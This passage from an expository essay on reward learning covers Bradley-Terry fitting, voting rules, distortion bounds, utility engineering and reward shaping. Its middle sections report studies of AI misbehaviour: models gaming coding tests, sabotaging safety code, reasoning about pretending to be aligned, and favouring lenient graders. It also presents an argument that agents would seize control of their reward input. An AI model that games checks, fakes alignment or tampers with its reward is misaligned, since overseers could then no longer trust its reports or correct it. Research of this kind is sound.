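P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is the score. A difference of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Fitting means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most probable. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing.

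These scores need not be vNM utilities, even though training maximises their expected value. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. The scores could then be 2, 1 and 0. Training would treat a sure B as being as good as an even chance of A or C, although nobody asked the raters about lotteries. The scores measure how consistently raters choose one response over another, and raters can choose consistently between two responses that differ only slightly in value.

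The gap between learned reward and utility widens when raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college admissions chatbot that could tell students about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer other content. Suppose these users make up 80% of the total and each gain 0.05 units of utility from the other content, while the remaining 20% each gain 1 unit from the grant information. The average utility is 0.2 for the grant information and 0.04 for the other content. But 80% of the comparisons favour the other content, so the reward model scores it higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

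More data would not help, because every comparison would come out the same if the low-income students gained only 0.01 from the information, yet leaving it out would then be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility. They also show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores rank responses correctly if each person's utility for a response is the average plus independent random variation with the same distribution for every response. The grant example fails this condition because people differ far more about the grant than about the alternative.

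Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and if each response can have any score, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count here is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one, which is its Borda count, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so responses with higher Borda counts have higher scores.

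An example shows how this differs from majority rule. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | 0 |

A majority prefers A to both alternatives, but B has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although only 40% do. Without C in the data, A would have scored higher than B. If C is a slightly worse paraphrase of B, adding it has moved B from second place to first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, because they often generate many versions of the same answer.

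Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who like A best falsely report the order A, C, B, then B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first.

There is a reasonable case for the Borda count because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, it rewards broad acceptability and ranks polarising responses lower. Critics object that this favours bland answers. If developers instead start by reducing the labels for each pair to a majority verdict, the scores follow the Copeland rule, which counts how many alternatives a response beats by majority. Under this rule, A wins in the table. *Differential Voting* (2026) shows that changing the loss function used for fitting can also change the voting rule, so developers who choose a loss function are also choosing how to settle disagreements.

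Sometimes no scores fit the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two thirds of raters prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three raters can produce this pattern even if each is consistent, by ranking the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. The Bradley-Terry formula requires the preferred response in each pair to score log 2 higher than the other, so the first response would have to score 3 log 2 higher than itself. The group's preferences are not transitive, so a more general utility function wouldn't fit them either.

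Dong and colleagues also argue that more detailed representations of responses can make reward models fit worse, because they expose more of these cycles. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the fit was often best at an intermediate level of detail. But if the scoring function can ignore the extra detail, a finer representation can't raise the lowest error achievable with unlimited data, so the worse fit at finer levels must come from limits on the scoring function or on training.

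### How much average utility the comparisons can preserve

So far, the students in the grant example have always chosen the response they prefer. If people with weak preferences instead answer almost at random, the comparisons contain some information about how strong preferences are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user whose utilities for two responses differ by d picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). With β = 10, the high-income students choose the other content only 62% of the time, while the low-income students almost always choose the grant information. The grant information then wins 50.2% of all comparisons and gets the higher score. With β = 20, choices are less random, and the grant information loses again, with about 42% of comparisons.

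Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the learned policy. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2. With β = 10, this means no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best average utility. For large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, even without the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With a limit on that movement, its distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it has no bound if the two responses in each comparison aren't sampled independently.

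Nash learning from human feedback matches the lower bound of about β/2. Instead of using scores, it looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against every other permitted policy. In the cycle of three responses, that policy chooses each with equal probability. Despite its better guarantee, Nash learning can still override a minority. When 80% of comparisons favour leaving out the grant information, it leaves the information out.

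Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed keeping a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset that mixes comparisons of helpfulness with comparisons of harmlessness, without labelling which was which. They then used jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a language model into giving harmful answers, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. A standard reward model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The distributional models did no better when each response was scored by the average of its distribution. When the researchers instead used a score near the bottom of the distribution, the rate fell to 13.4% in the best version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This cautious scoring helps with harmful answers but would do little for the grant information, because the bottom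 of a distribution doesn't show a large benefit to a minority.

### Training signal or goal

Even a perfect score might not describe what the trained model pursues. In many reinforcement learning algorithms, reward sets the size of a change to the policy. Suppose the robot arm presses its button with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), and θ starts at 0, so the probability is 50%. The arm presses the button and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, a policy-gradient method then increases θ by the reward times the slope of the logarithm of that probability. The slope is 0.5, so θ becomes 0.5 and the probability of pressing rises to 62%. The calculation doesn't require the arm to predict reward or have any concept of it.

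*Reward is not the optimization target*, an influential 2022 essay, argues that reward is not in general what a trained system tries to get, because training strengthens whatever led to the reward. Suppose a designer types 1 whenever a robot arm lights a distant lamp. If the arm has never tampered with the input line, training has never reinforced tampering. The arm may end up trying to light the lamp, or may merely acquire a habit of pressing. AIXI, by contrast, chooses its actions by predicted reward, so results about agents like AIXI, including those about the delusion box, don't automatically apply to trained networks.

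Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued for nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They consider an agent that learns what causes its reward and plans to get more of it. The hypothesis that reward depends on the lamp fits the training data as well as the hypothesis that it depends on the number arriving at the input. A capable agent could test the two hypotheses by changing the number without lighting the lamp. The test would favour the second, because the reward is the number, and the agent would then have a reason to take control of the input.

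This argument is sound for an agent that already plans to maximise reward, but according to the 2022 essay, training need not produce one. Imperfect rewards could push training towards such an agent. Suppose that in 990 of 1,000 runs the designer types 1 only if the lamp is lit. In the other 10, the real lamp is broken, but a convincing picture of a lit lamp earns a 1. An arm that pursues the lamp earns at most 990, while an arm that pursues the typed number can earn 1,000. Training favours the second arm, but only slightly, and only if the arm tries the picture at some point. Experiments with exploitable rewards are informative because they reward the two goals differently.

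In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in real coding environments where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the test program early with a code that signals success. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations that did not involve cheating. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In about half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its reasoning included pretending to be aligned.

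In another version, the researchers added an instruction permitting cheating to the training prompts. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward for cheating was the same, so the reward function alone can't explain what the model learned to do elsewhere, which supports the 2022 essay. However, the cheating itself followed the score instead of the intended task, as the opposing view predicts. Because the researchers told the model about the cheats, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover them by itself.

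Reinforcement learning can produce a model that seeks something other than reward, and *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Mia Taylor and colleagues, showed that a model can also learn to seek high scores without reinforcement learning. Taylor's team collected more than a thousand examples of an assistant exploiting flawed grading methods on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poems or simple functions. They then trained models to imitate the examples through supervised learning, with no reward signal. The trained models nevertheless preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when they could write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them the maximum reward.

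The theorems on expressiveness are about whether a reward function can give the right policies the highest expected return. They don't bear on this dispute, because training can produce a different policy, or one that matches the right policy only in the situations that came up during training.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

An alternative is to ignore the training reward and infer a utility function from the finished model's choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted each outcome with a normal distribution of utility, with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing a over b is

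Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. One of the distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues uses the same formula.

Mazeika and colleagues checked how well the fitted utilities predicted choices, how often preferences formed cycles, and whether the utility of a lottery matched the expected utility of its outcomes. All three measures improved as models became more capable, and the probability of a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models. This finding is stronger than the trivial claim that any behaviour maximises some utility, because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes beforehand and the choices could have failed to fit.

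The meaning of the utilities is less clear. The estimated utilities imply that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The models had to choose between two outcomes, and the researchers asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Suppose a model always picks A when A comes first, but picks A only 20% of the time when B comes first. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for A. Utilities can fit such averages very well, even though the order of the options affects the model's choices much more than the content does.

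In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested the stability of models' stated preferences on cultural values and found that results changed considerably with the format of the questions. A low rate of preference cycles therefore shows that a model is consistent under one procedure, but a claim about its values also needs agreement between procedures. It would also help to check whether the fitted utilities predict how the model acts, since answering questions about outcomes is a rather special kind of behaviour.

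### Whether reward is enough

*Reward is enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, made the most ambitious case for reward as the central concept. They proposed that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, and eventually run a company. A very simple reward could therefore require many abilities in a rich enough environment.

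The expressiveness results don't affect this argument. Maximising a reward can require great intelligence even if the reward can't express "press exactly once". The results do count against another claim in the paper, that a single number is general enough to represent goals. Silver and colleagues observe that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but Skalse and Abate proved that weighted sums are essentially the only combinations of expected returns that a Markov reward can represent.

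Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley replied that the pebble collector resembles the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about an AI that pursues one simple objective without limit. They want agents to receive a separate reward for each objective, including safety, law and social norms, together with a function that describes how the user values the combination. They also argue that a weighted sum can miss a good compromise. Suppose one policy scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 on both. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the extreme policies scores 5 or more, while the compromise scores 4. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss averages 5 on each objective, but every run is either slow or unsafe.

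A reward function that isn't a weighted sum of the objectives can score a compromise between them highest. Vamplew and colleagues object that the agent can then often receive a single reward only at the end of a run, when the total for each objective is known, so it gets less feedback. This is less of a problem for language models, because their developers already score complete responses. A developer could, for example, reward helpfulness only in responses that pass a threshold for safety.

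Their argument about changing preferences is stronger. If people's priorities shift, an agent trained on one combined number must learn a new policy, while an agent that has learned the separate returns for each objective can apply the new priorities directly. They concede that their approach needs more computing power and is less developed. Someone must also still choose the function that combines the objectives.

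Silver and Sutton restated the case for reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that agents will have to learn mostly from their own experience, because rewarding actions that people judge good in advance limits an agent to what people already recognise as good. They propose basing rewards on measurable results, such as heart rate, exam scores or carbon dioxide levels. To avoid committing to one crude measure, they suggest a learned reward function that combines such signals and adapts to feedback from users. For a user who wants to get fitter, the function might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and change the mixture when the user is dissatisfied.

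This improves on a fixed reward for pebbles because people can correct it. But the agent may be able to influence the feedback, as with the forged message in Dewey's value learner. If many users share one reward function, the developer must again decide how to combine their judgements.

### Utilities, preferences and norms

The argument for making utility the central concept is that utility functions are more general than reward functions, which the expressiveness results directly support. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, accepts this but points out that the extra generality makes it harder to learn what people want. If someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, she may like apples more, but a utility function that favours only this exact sequence fits her choices equally well. Some utility functions are also extremely hard to compute. Reward functions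 are useful partly because they are compact, so a designer who switches to utility functions needs other restrictions to replace the sum over steps.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al.) takes a more moderate position on reward. It recommends that the field stop concentrating on environments instead of agents and stop treating learning as something that ends with a solution. It also recommends keeping the reward hypothesis while bearing in mind the five axioms it requires. The paper objects to completeness and, citing the Allais paradox, to independence. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Under expected utility, the first choice requires 0.11u(1) to exceed 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0), and the second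 requires the reverse.

An agent that maximises the expected square root of its return is cautious and satisfies independence, so Abel and colleagues are too broad in concluding that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. Their practical advice to check the axioms before writing down a reward follows well from the theorems. They add that preferences are only one way to express goals.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject preferences as the target of alignment. They accept that Markov rewards can't easily express goals such as keeping a promise, and that neither rewards nor utilities can represent values that a person can't compare. Their deeper objection is that people form preferences only after judging options by concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, and weighing these judgements against each other where they can. A preference for one answer over another omits the reasons for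 it, so it is a poor guide to new situations.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. In the grant example, a standard for admissions advisers could require them to mention financial aid to students who may qualify, whatever most users prefer to read. This addresses a failure that a more expressive reward would not fix. But people would still have to resolve their disagreements in the negotiation, and developers would still need a way to train a model to follow the agreed standard, quite possibly with a reward. The expressiveness results support the paper's complaints about promises and incomparable values. They can't establish that standards should replace preferences, because that is a claim about which goals AI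 systems ought to have.

### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho keep reward without treating it as fundamental by borrowing the distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In their account, a reward function is syntax, its meaning is a preference over policies, and the rule for adding up rewards connects the two. The theorems on expressiveness then describe which preferences a given kind of reward function can and cannot express.

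They also explain why an agent needs goals in addition to behaviours. Suppose a rat has learned one path to a large piece of cheese that collects a small blue piece on the way, and another that collects a small pink piece. Averaging the paths could take it straight to the large cheese, missing both small pieces. The rat can collect all three by combining the goals first and then planning a path. Some notations make goals easier to combine than others, so expressiveness is only one reason to choose between them.

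On this view, two reward functions can mean the same thing. Abel and Ho's example is reward shaping, where a designer adds rewards for progress. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself for each minute by which she beats the previous day's time. If slower days cost nothing, she can alternate between 240 and 241 minutes and collect a reward every other day. The safe form, which Andrew Ng and colleagues identified in 1999, adds

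γφ(s′) − φ(s)

to each step from state s to state s′, where φ measures progress. Over an endless run with γ below 1 and φ bounded, the additions cancel except for −φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state s₀. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies is the same as before.

This proposal fits the expressiveness results better than treating reward as a goal in itself, because those results already compare reward functions by the preferences they express. It is less helpful for predicting how trained systems behave, since two reward functions with the same meaning can train an agent differently. One might give reward only at the end, while the other rewards progress at every step and so makes a good policy much easier to find. If training stops early, agents trained on the two may behave quite differently, even though their designers specified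 the same goal.
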